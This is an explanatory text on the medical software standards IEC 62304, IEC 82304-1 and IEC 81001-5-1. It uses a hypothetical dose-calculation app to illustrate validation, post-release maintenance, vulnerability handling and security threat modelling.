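Three nurses were used to the weaker vial, in which 6 ml contains 300 mg. They drew up 6 ml from the stronger vial, preparing twice the correct dose. The app met its specification, but under that specification nurses had to work out the volume.

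This example also shows why independence matters. A designer who assumed that hospitals stock only one strength would have put only that strength on the shelf, and all 20 nurses would have passed.

The app could also fail T-31 and pass V-03, if the dose took 2.5 seconds to appear but every nurse prepared it correctly. The manufacturer would then have to speed up the app or show that a longer limit was acceptable.

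### What happens after a failure

The team reports the failure to the problem resolution process in clause 9 of IEC 62304. The manufacturer might decide that the nurse should scan the vial so that the app can display "300 mg = 3 ml". That would change SYS-11 and REQ-31, and the risk analysis would have to cover new problems, such as a damaged barcode. After verifying the change, the team would repeat the affected part of the validation. It would need to revalidate the return to an earlier version only if the change affected that too.

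Clause 4 also allows the manufacturer to revise the use requirements as a result of validation. For example, the manufacturer could limit UR-03 to hospitals that stock only one strength and state the restriction in the instructions. This is legitimate if the restriction is realistic, but it lets a manufacturer under pressure rewrite the requirement to match the product. An assessor should look closely at any use requirement that changed after a failed test.

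The validation team writes the report, which must trace the results to the use requirements and show that the product meets them and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report also records the test conditions, any anomalies found, and each team member's name, organisation and role. The team must justify any departure from the plan. The report ends with a conclusion on whether the product is fit for its intended use, but the manufacturer decides whether to put it on the market.

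The standard does not set a number of participants. If all 20 nurses prepared the right dose in the repeated test, the true error rate could still be almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 preparations without an error to show that the rate was below 1%. Testing 20 nurses is therefore likely to reveal a common misunderstanding, but 20 is too few to rule out a rare one.

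Test V-03 also relies on the dosing rule being correct, so it would not reveal an error in the rule. The Johner Institute names usability validation and clinical evaluation as the most important methods for stand-alone software, and the app needs both. The usability test shows whether nurses can prepare the displayed dose, and the clinical evaluation shows whether that dose is right for the patient.

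### Clause 7: identification and accompanying documents

IEC 82304-1 defines a health software product as the software together with its accompanying documents. The product must carry the manufacturer's name or trademark, a product name or type reference, and a unique version identifier. Users must be able to see what they are using while the software runs, and a note recommends showing this on the start or login screen. Software can change without the user doing anything, so a nurse who reports a wrong dose needs to be able to tell which version produced it.

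There are two main documents, which may be electronic:

- **The instructions for use** cover the intended use, known problems and limitations, installation, starting and closing the software, operation, and secure disposal. They must explain every message that is not self-explanatory and what the user can do about it. A warning about a particular step has to come before that step.
- **The technical description** covers the hardware and software that the product needs, installation, maintenance, security settings and the network. It also gives the range, accuracy and precision of displayed values, or says where to find them. For the app, it would include the smallest and largest doses that the app can display and the rounding rules.

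The manufacturer must match the documents to the readers' education and training, and state any special skills the readers need. For the app, a nurse would mainly need the instructions, and the hospital's IT department would mainly need the technical description.

Good documentation cannot make up for a poor design. If the manufacturer responded to the three wrong doses by adding a warning about vial strengths to the instructions, few nurses would look it up during a night shift, and the product would probably fail validation again.

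### How much does the standard add for medical device manufacturers?

A manufacturer that followed only IEC 62304 would leave out validation, which IEC 82304-1 requires. Oliver Eidel, the founder of the consultancy OpenRegulatory, thinks IEC 82304-1 adds very little. In *IEC 82304*, Eidel (2024) advises manufacturers to "just comply with the 62304" and add IEC 82304-1 to their list of applicable standards, which is bad advice if taken literally. An anonymous reader also objected that a manufacturer can use IEC 62304 to verify a dosage calculation but not to validate its clinical claims. The reader added that some notified bodies, the organisations that assess medical devices for the EU market, want to see how a manufacturer meets each chapter of IEC 82304-1.

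Eidel's view is more convincing for a manufacturer that already validates its product for other reasons. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's medical device regulation, requires manufacturers to take validation into account when they develop software. The technical documentation must also include the results and critical analyses of all verification and validation tests. ISO 13485, the quality management standard, also covers validation in its clause on design and development.

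In 2024, a manufacturer of diagnostic software asked in an online forum what IEC 82304-1 added to that clause. Vincins (2024), in *Applicability/inter-relation of IEC 62304, IEC 82304 and ISO 13485*, replied that the three standards overlap and that such a company would most likely apply them all. Vincins did not name any validation task that ISO 13485 lacks.

For the app's manufacturer, then, IEC 82304-1 probably creates few new duties but makes existing ones more specific. It spells out tasks that a general duty to validate leaves unstated, such as checking that a hospital can return to an earlier version and listing the app's error messages. The Johner Institute says manufacturers can almost use the clause on accompanying documents as a checklist.

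The institute is less happy with the validation clause, because it says little about how to validate and does not separate usability validation from clinical validation. It also finds the term "use requirements" confusing. If the term covers only what users need, validation would mean only usability testing, which the drafters did not intend. But the list in clause 4 contains many other kinds of requirement. The criticism is fair, because a manufacturer could satisfy the wording with something like test V-03 and never question the 15 mg per kilogram, unless it had written a use requirement that the dose be clinically correct.

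### Its value for software outside medical device law

The standard matters more for products that the law does not treat as medical devices, because their makers may have no other duty to validate them. According to the annex in *健康软件 第 1 部分*, an earlier ISO report on health software standards found that stand-alone health apps seemed to lack safety and security standards, and IEC 82304-1 was meant to fill the gap. Its examples of covered products include electronic health records, fitness-centre software and apps that predict the best time to conceive. It excludes billing systems and software for training nurses.

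Before the standard was finished, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) used its draft definition of health software in a voluntary guideline for developers, *ヘルスソフトウェア開発に関する基本的考え方 開発ガイドライン 2014（手引き）* (2014). The Australian Digital Health Agency lists the finished standard on its website for developers. Neither step obliges companies to follow the standard.

The main obstacle is the amount of work. IEC 82304-1 has only 28 pages, almost half of them without requirements, but it also requires compliance with most of IEC 62304. The Johner Institute says that even medical device manufacturers struggle with those requirements, and that they may frighten the maker of a fitness app. Class A involves less work, but the maker would still have to learn a system designed for medical devices to find out that its app is in class A.

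Unregulated products also get less outside checking. IEC has manufacturers assess and document their own compliance, and mentions external assessment only for products subject to regulation. A hospital buying an unregulated records system can partly make up for this by asking for the validation report before it signs the contract. The report would list who tested the system, the test conditions and the problems found.

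## What do the standards require after release?

After release, a manufacturer has to watch for faults, decide which ones need correcting and inform the people affected. IEC 62304 covers this in clause 6, on maintenance, and clause 9, on problem resolution. Clause 9 also applies during development. Even a class A program needs a maintenance plan.

### The maintenance plan and the problem report

The maintenance plan describes how the manufacturer will receive, record and evaluate feedback, and the criteria it will use to decide whether feedback is a problem. The plan also covers risk management, version control and updates to SOUP. It can be combined with the development plan, as in OpenRegulatory's *Software Development and Maintenance Plan* template and RespiraWorks' plan.

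IEC defines a problem report as a record of behaviour that a user or other interested person believes to be unsafe, unsuitable for the intended use or contrary to the specification. The person does not have to be right. If a nurse complains that the dose-calculation app refuses to show a dose because the kidney result is 50 hours old, that can be a problem report, even though the app is working as specified. The manufacturer can reject a report as a misunderstanding, an error or an insignificant event. Manufacturers need this freedom but could also use it to dismiss inconvenient reports, so an auditor has reason to read some of the rejected ones.

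Each problem report must state how critical the problem is, for example to safety, security or performance. OpenRegulatory's *SOP Software Problem Resolution*, a template for a company procedure, has staff enter problems in a ticketing system, along with the affected device and version. If the software is already on the market, the manufacturer must also evaluate how the problem affects safety, whether the software needs to change and whether the law requires any action.

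### A rounding error in the app

Suppose three hospitals' record systems send weights in pounds. The app converts them to kilograms, but a programming mistake rounds them to the nearest whole kilogram. A premature baby weighs 3.5 pounds (1.59 kg) and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram. The app calculates with 2 kg and shows 30 mg instead of 24 mg. A pharmacist notices the error and phones the manufacturer before anyone gives the drug.

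The manufacturer could keep the following records:

| Step | Clause of IEC 62304 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 6.2.1 | Log entry F-212: the pharmacist's call |
| Problem report | 6.2.1, 9.1 | PR-58: wrong dose in version 2.3.0, critical for safety |
| Investigation and safety evaluation | 6.2.1, 9.2 | Findings in PR-58, new entry in the risk management file |
| Warning | 9.3, 6.2.5 | Notice N-07 to the hospitals |
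| Change request | 6.2.3 | CR-41, with an analysis of its effects |
| Approval | 6.2.4, 8.2.1 | Signed decision, linked to CR-41 and PR-58 |
| Modification | 6.3.1 | Code of version 2.3.1, revised unit design |
| Repeat verification | 5.7.3, 9.7, 9.8 | New results for test T-22 and the regression tests |
| Release | 6.3.2, 5.8 | Release record, archived version 2.3.1 |
| Notice of the correction | 6.2.5 | Notice N-08, with installation instructions |
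| Closure and search for trends | 9.6, 9.7 | Closed PR-58, trend review |

The investigation found that the tests missed the fault because test T-22 used only an adult of 154 pounds (69.85 kg). Requirement REQ-22 allows an error of 1% in converted weights, and rounding 69.85 kg to 70 kg changes the weight by only 0.2%, so the test passed. Rounding can add or remove up to half a kilogram, which is 1% for a patient of 50 kg but 33% for a baby of 1.5 kg.

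The investigators also find that a risk control failed. The app should block any dose of this drug above 18 mg per kilogram, and 30 mg is almost 19 mg per kilogram for this baby. But the check used the rounded weight too, so it calculated only 15 mg per kilogram. The manufacturer therefore has to revise its risk analysis as well as its code.

The manufacturer can warn people before it finishes the correction. On the same day, it could tell the three hospitals to calculate doses by hand for patients under 50 kg. Under clause 6.2.5, the manufacturer must inform users and regulators about problems and available changes, but only as local regulations require, so national law determines whether it must report the rounding error to a regulator.

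Before approving the change request, the manufacturer must analyse how the change would affect its own organisation, the released software and any connected systems. Correcting the conversion would affect only the app. If the manufacturer instead asked the hospitals to send kilograms, they would have to change three record systems, which might cause errors in other programs that expect pounds.

Next, the manufacturer repeats the development activities that the modification makes necessary. *What You need to know about IEC 62304*, a guide from the software security company Security Compass, says that changes need "the same rigor as the initial development". The work must be done equally well, but a small change requires less of it. To correct one line, for example, the team has to write code, verify the unit and repeat system tests, but it hardly needs a new architecture.

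Regression tests check that a change has not broken anything that worked before. In the app, removing the rounding might make the weight appear as 1.587573295 kg, which a hurried nurse could misread. The team would have to resolve that before release. The manufacturer can then reissue the whole app or only the changed parts, with the tools to install them.

A problem can also show that part of the software is in the wrong safety class. Suppose the manufacturer had segregated the conversion from the rest of the app and put it in class B. If a wrong weight can lead to a dose that causes permanent injury, the conversion belongs in class C. The manufacturer must then document the new class and write the missing detailed design.

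The search for trends covers earlier faults as well as the current one. If this is the third conversion error in a year, the manufacturer should probably review all its conversion tests instead of just adding one test case for a baby to T-22.

### Updates to SOUP and components that become obsolete

The manufacturer must plan how it will evaluate and implement upgrades, bug fixes and patches for SOUP, and what it will do when a component becomes obsolete. It does not have to install every new version.

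Suppose the supplier of the app's message library replaces version 4.2.1 with 4.3.0, which fixes two faults. One affects X-ray images, which the app never reads. The other can make a weight arrive without its unit, so the manufacturer has good reason to upgrade. But version 4.3.0 may contain new faults, and the team would have to repeat its tests of weights, units and laboratory results before releasing the app with it. A patch for a security vulnerability also goes through change control.

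If the supplier abandons the library, the app will keep working for a while, but nobody will fix the next fault. The manufacturer can switch to another library or, if the licence allows, maintain the old one itself. Either could take months, so it helps to watch for end-of-support announcements.

IEC 82304-1 defines maintenance broadly, with four kinds of modification. Correcting the rounding error is corrective maintenance, while adapting the app to a new tablet operating system is adaptive. Adding a drug is perfective, because it implements a new requirement. Replacing an ageing library to make the app easier to maintain is preventive.

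### The shorter route for legacy software

Many medical programs are older than IEC 62304, so their manufacturers cannot show that they followed it. Since 2015, clause 4.4 has offered an alternative to clauses 5 to 9 for this legacy software. IEC defines legacy software as medical device software that was legally placed on the market and is still sold, but lacks sufficient evidence that it complies with the current version of the standard. New products cannot qualify, but software that complied with the previous version can become legacy software when the standard is revised.

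Suppose the manufacturer still sells a desktop dose calculator from 2003. It would have to:

1. assess reports of incidents and near incidents from users and its own staff;
2. analyse the risks of continued use, including whether the existing risk controls still work;
3. compare its documents with those that the standard requires for requirements, architecture, system testing and risk management in the program's safety class;
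4. judge how much each missing document would reduce the risk, and produce those that are worth the effort;
5. record the version and the reasons for continuing to use it.

The manufacturer needs at least records of system tests. If it has none for the desktop program, it must test the program now. It may also find that the requirements from 2003 do not mention the maximum dose, although the program enforces one. A note in clause 4.4 advises manufacturers to include such risk controls in the requirements. A description of the architecture might be worth writing if nobody at the company remembers which parts of the program handle doses.

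The comparison leaves out detailed design, unit verification and integration testing. This is sensible, because a design document written 20 years after the code would probably do little for safety. But the manufacturer then relies heavily on field experience, and users report only the faults they notice. In a hospital that treats few premature babies, the app's rounding error could have gone unnoticed for years.

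The alternative route does not exempt later work from the standard. If the manufacturer corrects a formula in the desktop program, it must follow clause 6, and it must handle new problems under clause 9.

The route is also less useful to a manufacturer that claims compliance with IEC 82304-1, which does not adopt clause 4.4. Such a manufacturer would have to show that its own methods gave equivalent results, which would be hard for a class C program without a detailed design.

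### What IEC 82304-1 adds after release

IEC 62304's definition of a life-cycle model ends at release, as the Johner Institute's *Software life cycle* points out, although the standard also has requirements for maintenance. Clause 8 of IEC 82304-1 requires manufacturers to react to errors, revalidate the changed parts of the software, update the accompanying documents and communicate all this, according to the Johner Institute's *IEC 82304 is now available*. The institute says these duties sound trivial but manufacturers very often fail to meet them. It considers the clause less relevant to medical device manufacturers because the EU's medical device regulation is more detailed.

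For revalidation, the manufacturer has little reason to repeat the whole simulated night shift, because correcting the conversion does not change the nurses' screen. A few nurses could use the hospital's own tablets to prepare doses for babies whose weights arrive in pounds. If the manufacturer also adds a warning for very low weights, it should test whether nurses understand the warning.

**Communication.** IEC 82304-1 distinguishes the user from the responsible organisation, such as a hospital. The hospital's IT department needs to know how to install version 2.3.1, and the nurses need to know which doses may be wrong until it is installed. A notice that reaches only the IT department would leave the babies at risk. With a consumer app, one person can be both the user and the responsible organisation.

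The manufacturer also has to support returning to an earlier version, and the correction complicates this. A hospital that goes from version 2.3.1 back to 2.3.0 reintroduces the rounding error, so the manufacturer would have to warn hospitals against returning to 2.3.0 or provide a corrected copy of it.

**Decommissioning and disposal.** When a hospital stops using the app, its tablets might still hold patients' names and a log of calculated doses. If the hospital sells the tablets without erasing them, the buyer may be able to read the data, but erasing them too early may destroy evidence needed to investigate an overdose. The instructions should therefore include steps for transferring the log, checking the copy and only then deleting the original.

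### No deadlines for fixes and no minimum support period

IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to monitor feedback, prepare problem reports and release modifications in a controlled way, but it sets no time limits for these tasks. IEC 82304-1 requires manufacturers to plan for "timely" security patches and updates but does not define "timely". OpenRegulatory's template leaves the performance indicators for problem resolution blank, so each company chooses its own. Neither standard appears to set a minimum support period.

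A single deadline for all faults would work badly. Thirty days is far too long for a fault that can kill a patient, but it may be too short for a redesign that needs another test with nurses, and a rushed correction can also do harm.

Still, a hospital cannot tell from a claim of compliance how long it would wait for a correction. If the manufacturer corrects the conversion in 10 days and the hospital updates its tablets on the first Monday of each month, the faulty version could stay in use for up to 45 days. The manufacturer controls only the first 10 days, since IEC 62304 does not require a hospital to install updates.

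The manufacturer can set targets in its maintenance plan, such as one day to assess a safety problem and 10 days to correct it. An auditor can then check whether the manufacturer meets them. A hospital can write similar targets into the purchase contract and require the manufacturer to support the app until a set date.

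## What do the two standards themselves say about security?

Both standards require manufacturers to address security, but neither specifies how secure a product has to be. Only two requirements in IEC 62304 mention security, one on software requirements and one on problem reports, though several others affect it. IEC 82304-1 goes further and lists security topics that the manufacturer must address for the finished product.

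### The security clauses in both texts

A clause can require the manufacturer to consider a topic, carry out a security task, or reach a stated level of protection. For the login to the dose-calculation app, "specify how users log in" would require the manufacturer to consider a topic, "have someone try to break the login" would require a task, and "lock the app after at most 5 minutes without use" would set a level of protection.

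| Clause | Subject | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| **IEC 62304** | | |
| 5.2.2 e | Security requirements, with malware protection as one example | Consider |
| 5.2.2 h, i | Installation, operation and maintenance | Consider |
| 5.2.2 j | IT networks, including protocols and unavailable services | Consider |
| 6.1 f | Procedures for upgrades and patches to SOUP | Task |
| 7.1.3 | Suppliers' published fault lists for SOUP (classes B and C) | Task |
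| 9.1 | Criticality of each problem, for example to security | Consider |
| **IEC 82304-1** | | |
| 4.1 b | Characteristics related to safety and security, with hazards and risks | Task |
| 4.2 d | Privacy and security requirements | Consider |
| 4.2 f | Support for timely security patches, intact installation and irreversible deletion | Consider |
| 4.2 g | Legal rules for protected information | Consider |
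| 4.5 f | Features to detect, log and act on security breaches | Consider |
| 4.5 g | Features that protect essential functions after a breach | Consider |
| 4.5 h | Recovery of the configuration by an authorised user | Consider |
| 7.2.3 | Security and network information in the technical description | Task |
| 8.4 | Communication with customers after release | Task |

Ten of the 15 entries only require the manufacturer to consider a topic, and none sets a level of protection. Of the five tasks, the two on SOUP concern faults in general, and another two concern information for customers. The only task that deals directly with security risk is the initial risk assessment in clause 4.1 of IEC 82304-1, and the standard prescribes no method for it. The clause refers to "safety and/or security", so a manufacturer could argue that assessing safety alone is enough.

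Some duties to consider a topic are stricter than others. Clause 5.2.2 of IEC 62304 applies "as appropriate" and clause 4.5 of IEC 82304-1 applies "as applicable", so a manufacturer can leave out items that do not fit its product. Clause 4.2 d of IEC 82304-1 has no such qualification, so even the maker of a fertility app must write privacy and security requirements that address areas such as authorised use, authentication, the integrity of health data and protection against malicious intent.

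A few items come close to setting a level of security because they describe a result. Under clause 4.5 g, for example, the app might let a nurse type in a weight and calculate the dose offline if an attacker has tampered with the network connection. But the clause does not specify how skilled an attacker the feature must withstand. Similarly, "irreversible" deletion could mean overwriting a file once or physically destroying the tablet.

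Much of the specific security content is in notes, which are not binding. IEC added malware protection to IEC 62304 in 2015 as an example in a note. A note in IEC 82304-1 refers readers to the technical report IEC TR 80001-2-2 for a list of security capabilities. IEC (2025) has since replaced that report with the specification IEC TS 81001-2-2, whose list includes automatic logoff, audit controls, emergency access and malware protection. The note still refers to the old report because the committees confirmed IEC 82304-1 unchanged in September 2021.

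The manufacturer provides information about the network, but the hospital makes most of the decisions. According to a note in IEC's definition, the organisation responsible for using the product defines the scope of the IT network. That network may contain general computing components not designed for health care. The app's manufacturer can therefore describe the wireless network the app needs but cannot make the hospital provide it. This is one reason critics say the standards neglect deployment settings.

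### What happens once a manufacturer writes a security requirement

The standards are much stricter once the manufacturer has written a security requirement. Suppose it writes requirement SEC-04: "The app locks after 5 minutes without use." Under clause 5.7 of IEC 62304, the team must test the lock or verify it another way. If the lock is also a use requirement, the validation plan under clause 6.1 of IEC 82304-1 must cover it, so someone has to check that it works on a ward.

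But the manufacturer could also have written "8 hours". The team would then test an 8-hour lock and record a pass, and anyone who found a tablet on a trolley during the shift could read patients' data. An assessor could question the figure, but neither standard sets a limit to compare it with.

There are good reasons not to set the same technical security requirements for every product. A 5-minute automatic lock may suit an ordinary ward but delay treatment in an emergency room, and a required encryption method could become unsafe before the committee revised the text. IEC 82304-1 also covers products as different as hospital record systems and fitness software. These are weaker reasons for leaving out security tasks, because a manufacturer can look for likely attacks on any of these products, even if the right protection differs.

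In *CyMed*, a framework for testing the security of connected medical devices, Scherb, Hadayah and Heitz (2023) state that IEC 62304 "does not cover cybersecurity yet". This is too strong, since clause 5.2.2 e covers security requirements. They also say that existing guidance lacks concrete methods for secure development and testing, which is true of these two standards.

### How many of IEC 62304's requirements concern security?

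Han, Sinha and Lowe (2020), in *Assessing Support for Industry Standards in Reference Medical Software Architectures*, identified 127 quality requirements in IEC 62304 and matched them to ISO/IEC 25010, an international model that divides software quality into 8 characteristics and 31 sub-characteristics. They named the 2006 edition, but one requirement they quote has the wording of the 2015 amendment.

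| Quality | Requirements | Share of 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional appropriateness: the functions help users do their tasks | 67 | 53% |
| Co-existence: the product can share an environment with other software | 27 | 21% |
| Maintainability | 22 | 17% |
| Security | 8 | 6% |
| Usability | 1 | 1% |
| Reliability | 1 | 1% |

The figures add up to 126, so one requirement is missing from the published results. Of the eight security requirements, six concern authenticity, meaning that a person or system is who or what it claims to be. One concerns data integrity and one concerns accountability. Han and colleagues assigned none to confidentiality, the protection of data from unauthorised readers.

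Han and colleagues also mapped ISO 13485, ISO 14971 and the usability standard IEC 62366. Across these three standards and IEC 62304, they assigned 9 of 359 requirements (2.5%) to security, and eight of the nine came from IEC 62304. These counts do not support the abstract, which lists security among the qualities that medical device standards "highly emphasise".

The mapping is rough. For example, Han and colleagues put the duty to plan integration and its tests under co-existence, although integration is mainly about whether the product's own parts work together. They acknowledge that the mapping involved subjective judgement and suggest that an independent expert check it.

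A more basic difficulty is that ISO/IEC 25010 describes qualities of a product, while IEC 62304 mostly describes tasks for the manufacturer. A requirement to write a plan does not clearly fit any of those qualities, which may be why more than half of the requirements were classified under functional appropriateness. Counting requirements also gives them equal weight, though one requirement to analyse likely attacks could matter more than ten to keep records. Still, the low figure for security is consistent with the wording of the clauses.

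### Why the safety class is a poor guide to security effort

The safety class depends on how badly a software failure could hurt someone, but attackers may want something else, such as data or network access.

Suppose the app's manufacturer also sells a reporting program that counts the doses of each drug a ward has used. Nobody uses these figures to treat patients, so the program is class A. But it stores the names and diagnoses of 200,000 patients and has its own account on the hospital's record system.

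The manufacturer must still consider security requirements for the reporting program and test any that it writes. But in class A it can skip analyzing common defects, checking suppliers' fault lists, and documenting the architecture, which would show what the program connects to.

The theft of the 200,000 records could also fall outside the risk analysis. IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Someone may lose a job over a leaked diagnosis without suffering any of these, though severe distress might count as damage to health. IEC 82304-1 partly closes this gap because it also applies to software whose security failures would undermine privacy, but this does not change the safety class.

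The account on the record system is also a danger, because if it can change records, anyone who steals its password can alter the weights that the class C app uses. The standard's wording allows the argument that the reporting program "can contribute to a hazardous situation" and therefore does not belong in class A. But that reading would put a large share of the programs on a hospital network in class C, and the classes would no longer distinguish between them.

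A higher class would also add mostly the wrong work. The manufacturer would have to write a detailed design for every unit of the reporting program, but would still not have to write a threat model, which is a structured description of who might attack a system, by what route and with what effect. Giving the program a read-only account, limited to the records it needs, would be more useful.

Software can also have a high safety class but a low security risk. A dose calculator on a device with no network connection and no stored data could be class C because a wrong result might kill someone, but it offers an attacker very little. Keeping the device in a locked cupboard might be the most useful protection.

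### Why random-failure reasoning fits attackers badly

Safety analysis often treats failures as accidents that occur with some frequency. This works reasonably well for a tired pharmacist who misses one wrong dose in 100, but not for an attacker, who chooses the error, the patient and the time.

Suppose an attacker changes a child's weight in the record system from 20 kg to 40 kg. The app shows 600 mg instead of 300 mg. The pharmacist reads the same record, also calculates 600 mg and releases the drug. The pharmacist's check catches 99% of random errors in the app, but it would catch almost no errors caused by altered records unless someone noticed that the child looked lighter than 40 kg.

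The same problem affects calculations with several safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 1 error in 100 and fail independently, both miss 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But if both rely on a computer that an attacker controls, the probability that both fail could be close to 1.

Experience in the field is also less reassuring. A fault triggered only by a 5,000-character patient name might never appear in normal use, but an attacker can deliberately send that name to every hospital using the app in a single night. The probability of an attack can also jump suddenly when somebody publishes instructions for it.

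The rule that manufacturers must set the probability of software failure to 1 helps somewhat, because a manufacturer choosing the app's safety class cannot dismiss a wrong dose by arguing that an attack on the app is unlikely. But the manufacturer can still rely on estimated probabilities for the other events in the chain, and an attacker can make those estimates wrong. The rule also does not help identify how an attacker would get in.

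Puder and colleagues note that manufacturers commonly use failure mode and effects analysis for safety risks, but that this method is "not designed for security risk analysis". The analyst looks for ways a part could fail and works out the consequences. Puder and colleagues instead recommend an attacker-centred method, in which the analyst lists possible attackers' aims and methods, identifies the weak points exposed to them, and compares the protection needed with what already exists.

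One technique they describe is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed. A team draws the paths that data take through a system and checks them for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. To check for tampering on the path that a child's weight takes to the tablet, the team would ask who can change the record or the message. Neither standard requires this kind of analysis, although IEC (2021) later published IEC 81001-5-1, which adds security tasks to the life cycle.

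### A vulnerability in the app's message library

Suppose the app now contains version 4.3.0 of the message library, and a security researcher discovers that a very long patient name makes the library run an attacker's commands. Anyone on the hospital's network who can send the app a message could change the displayed doses. The researcher publishes the details, and the supplier releases a corrected version, 4.3.1, the same day.

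| Step | What the standards require | What they leave to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Find out | Monitor feedback (IEC 62304, 6.2.1.1) and have a procedure for SOUP patches (6.1 f) | Whether and how often to search vulnerability databases |
| Check whether the app is affected | Keep the name, maker and version of SOUP (IEC 62304, 8.1.2) | An SBOM, a list of the product's components and versions |
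| Assess the problem | Write a problem report (IEC 62304, 9.1) and evaluate the effect on safety (6.2.1.3) | A threat model and a rating of exploitability |
| Protect hospitals in the meantime | Control unacceptable risks | Which temporary measures to offer, and how soon |
| Correct and test | Control the change, repeat the affected work (IEC 62304, 6.3 and 8.2) and revalidate (IEC 82304-1, 8.3) | A penetration test, in which testers try to break in |
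| Inform people | Notify as local regulations require (IEC 62304, 6.2.5) and communicate with customers (IEC 82304-1, 8.4) | Coordinated disclosure with the researcher |

The manufacturer must check the supplier's fault list, but this might reveal the vulnerability too late, because the researcher could publish it in the CVE database, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, before the supplier updates its list. A note in IEC 82304-1 mentions reports from authorities and software suppliers as sources of information, but does not require anyone to read them. A manufacturer that waited for a hospital to report the problem could argue that it was monitoring feedback.

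Manual searches are also a lot of work. Scherb and colleagues point out that modern software often has hundreds of dependencies, which are hard to check once and even harder to monitor continuously. They recommend automatic scanners that compare a product's components with the CVE database.

**Checking the components.** The manufacturer's records should show that the app contains version 4.3.0. But the fault might be in a smaller library inside the message library, which the manufacturer may not have listed separately. An SBOM from the supplier could reveal that smaller library, and RAPS describes tools that compare an SBOM with known vulnerabilities. The hospital could also use an SBOM for the app to check for itself whether its tablets were affected, but neither standard requires the manufacturer to supply one.

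An attacker could cause an overdose, so the mandatory safety evaluation would probably lead to a correction, but it would not establish how easy the attack is. A fault that anyone on the guest wireless network can exploit is more urgent than one that requires an unlocked tablet, even if both could cause the same overdose. An exploitability rating would show this difference, but the manufacturer can choose whether to make one.

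If the fault instead exposed only patients' names, the manufacturer might find no effect on safety and see little reason to act. A written requirement that only authorised users can read patient data would give it a reason, because the app would then violate its own specification. The security topics in clauses 5.2.2 e and 4.2 d help in this case only if the manufacturer wrote a suitable requirement years earlier.

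According to Scherb and colleagues, manufacturers cannot patch connected medical devices as fast as ordinary computers because a patch has to pass the required certifications. RAPS suggests temporary measures such as limiting network access to particular addresses or isolating the system completely. The hospital could let the tablets receive messages only from the record system. Complete isolation would protect better against this attack, but the app could no longer read weights or kidney results, so nurses would have to calculate doses by hand.

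**Testing the correction.** The existing regression tests send the app ordinary messages, so they would pass with either the vulnerable or the corrected library. They show that the app still works, but not that the correction blocks the attack. The manufacturer could add a test with a 5,000-character name, but this would cover only the known attack.

A penetration test could reveal other ways in. Scherb and colleagues also describe fuzzing, in which a program generates many unusual inputs and monitors the software for crashes. Fuzzing the message library might have exposed the fault before the researcher found it. IEC 82304-1 requires the manufacturer to validate the security use requirements, but the manufacturer can choose a method that doesn't involve attempting an attack, such as inspection or peer review.

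In a coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately and agrees with the manufacturer on when to publish it, so that customers can install a fix first. Clause 7.2.1 of IEC 82304-1 requires the app's documents to include the manufacturer's contact details and website, so a researcher who found a fault in the app itself would at least know where to report it. But neither standard requires the manufacturer to have a procedure for such reports or to agree on a publication date. A researcher who gets no reply might publish the details while hospitals are still using the vulnerable version.

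## Which security tasks does IEC 81001-5-1 add?

IEC 81001-5-1 requires several security tasks that IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1 leave to the manufacturer's discretion, including threat modelling, penetration testing and a procedure for receiving vulnerability reports. It applies to all health software, so it covers the dose-calculation app whether or not the app is legally a medical device.

### From industrial control systems to health software

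The tasks come from IEC 62443-4-1 (2018), a standard for makers of industrial control systems, such as the computers that open valves in a chemical plant. It groups their work into eight practices: security management, security requirements, secure design, secure implementation, security testing, handling of security problems, security updates, and guidelines for users. Hospitals share some difficulties with factories, since both keep equipment for many years and the organisation that runs the network usually didn't write the software.

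The health project began in September 2018, according to PMDA, and produced IEC's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2021). This standard rearranges the tasks in the order of IEC 62304, so clause 5 again covers development and clause 9 covers problem resolution. According to PMDA's *医療機器のセキュリティ規格 IEC 81001-5-1について* (2022), device manufacturers already had these processes, so the standard adds activities to them instead of setting up a separate security process. The app's team can therefore put a penetration test in the same test plan as the check of the 48-hour rule.

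A manufacturer that follows IEC 81001-5-1 does not automatically meet IEC 62443-4-1, the industrial standard. One annex of IEC 81001-5-1 compares the two standards, and another lists the extra documents that IEC 62443-4-1 calls for.

### Security context, requirements and design

The manufacturer must first assign responsibilities for security and make sure that the people responsible have the necessary expertise. If it pays another company to write a security-related component, that company must also follow a secure life cycle. The Johner Institute warns that small suppliers often know little about software security, and that attackers look for such suppliers.

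Next comes the security context, which IEC defines as the minimum requirements and assumptions about the software's environment. For the app, the manufacturer might assume that:

- every nurse has a personal account;
- the hospital encrypts its wireless network;
- only the IT department can install programs on the tablets;
- the tablets run an operating system that still receives security updates.

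If ten nurses share one password, the first assumption is false and the app's access log is almost useless. Writing the assumptions down at least lets the hospital object before it buys the app.

The analysis covers more software than a safety analysis would, including drivers and operating systems, because attackers do not keep to the intended use. The security requirements must also cover installation, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. PMDA explains that the reviewers should include developers, testers, a security adviser and people with other relevant knowledge, such as clinicians. A clinician might point out, for example, that a 16-character password is unworkable during a resuscitation.

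Threat modelling connects these requirements to the design. The manufacturer identifies vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the possible effects, then estimates the risks, controls them and monitors whether the controls work. An annex describes several methods, including STRIDE, and the manufacturer can choose which to use. The design must include a response to each threat in the model, and the system tests must check that the response works.

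PMDA shows how this fits into ISO 14971. If the app does not check who sent a message, that is a vulnerability. Someone who imitates the record system is a threat, and the false weight they send is the adverse effect. The app then displays a wrong dose, which is the kind of hazardous situation that safety engineers already analyse.

Defence in depth means using several independent protections, on the assumption that an attacker will probably get past any one of them. PMDA describes this as a recommendation within the requirement for a secure architecture. Other good practices include giving each part of the program only the access it needs, removing debugging functions before release, and documenting every trust boundary (a point where the level of trust changes). In the app, one trust boundary lies between the hospital network and the component that reads messages.

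Security controls must not undermine safety or performance. PMDA gives the examples of a complicated login on emergency equipment and antivirus software that slows a medical device.

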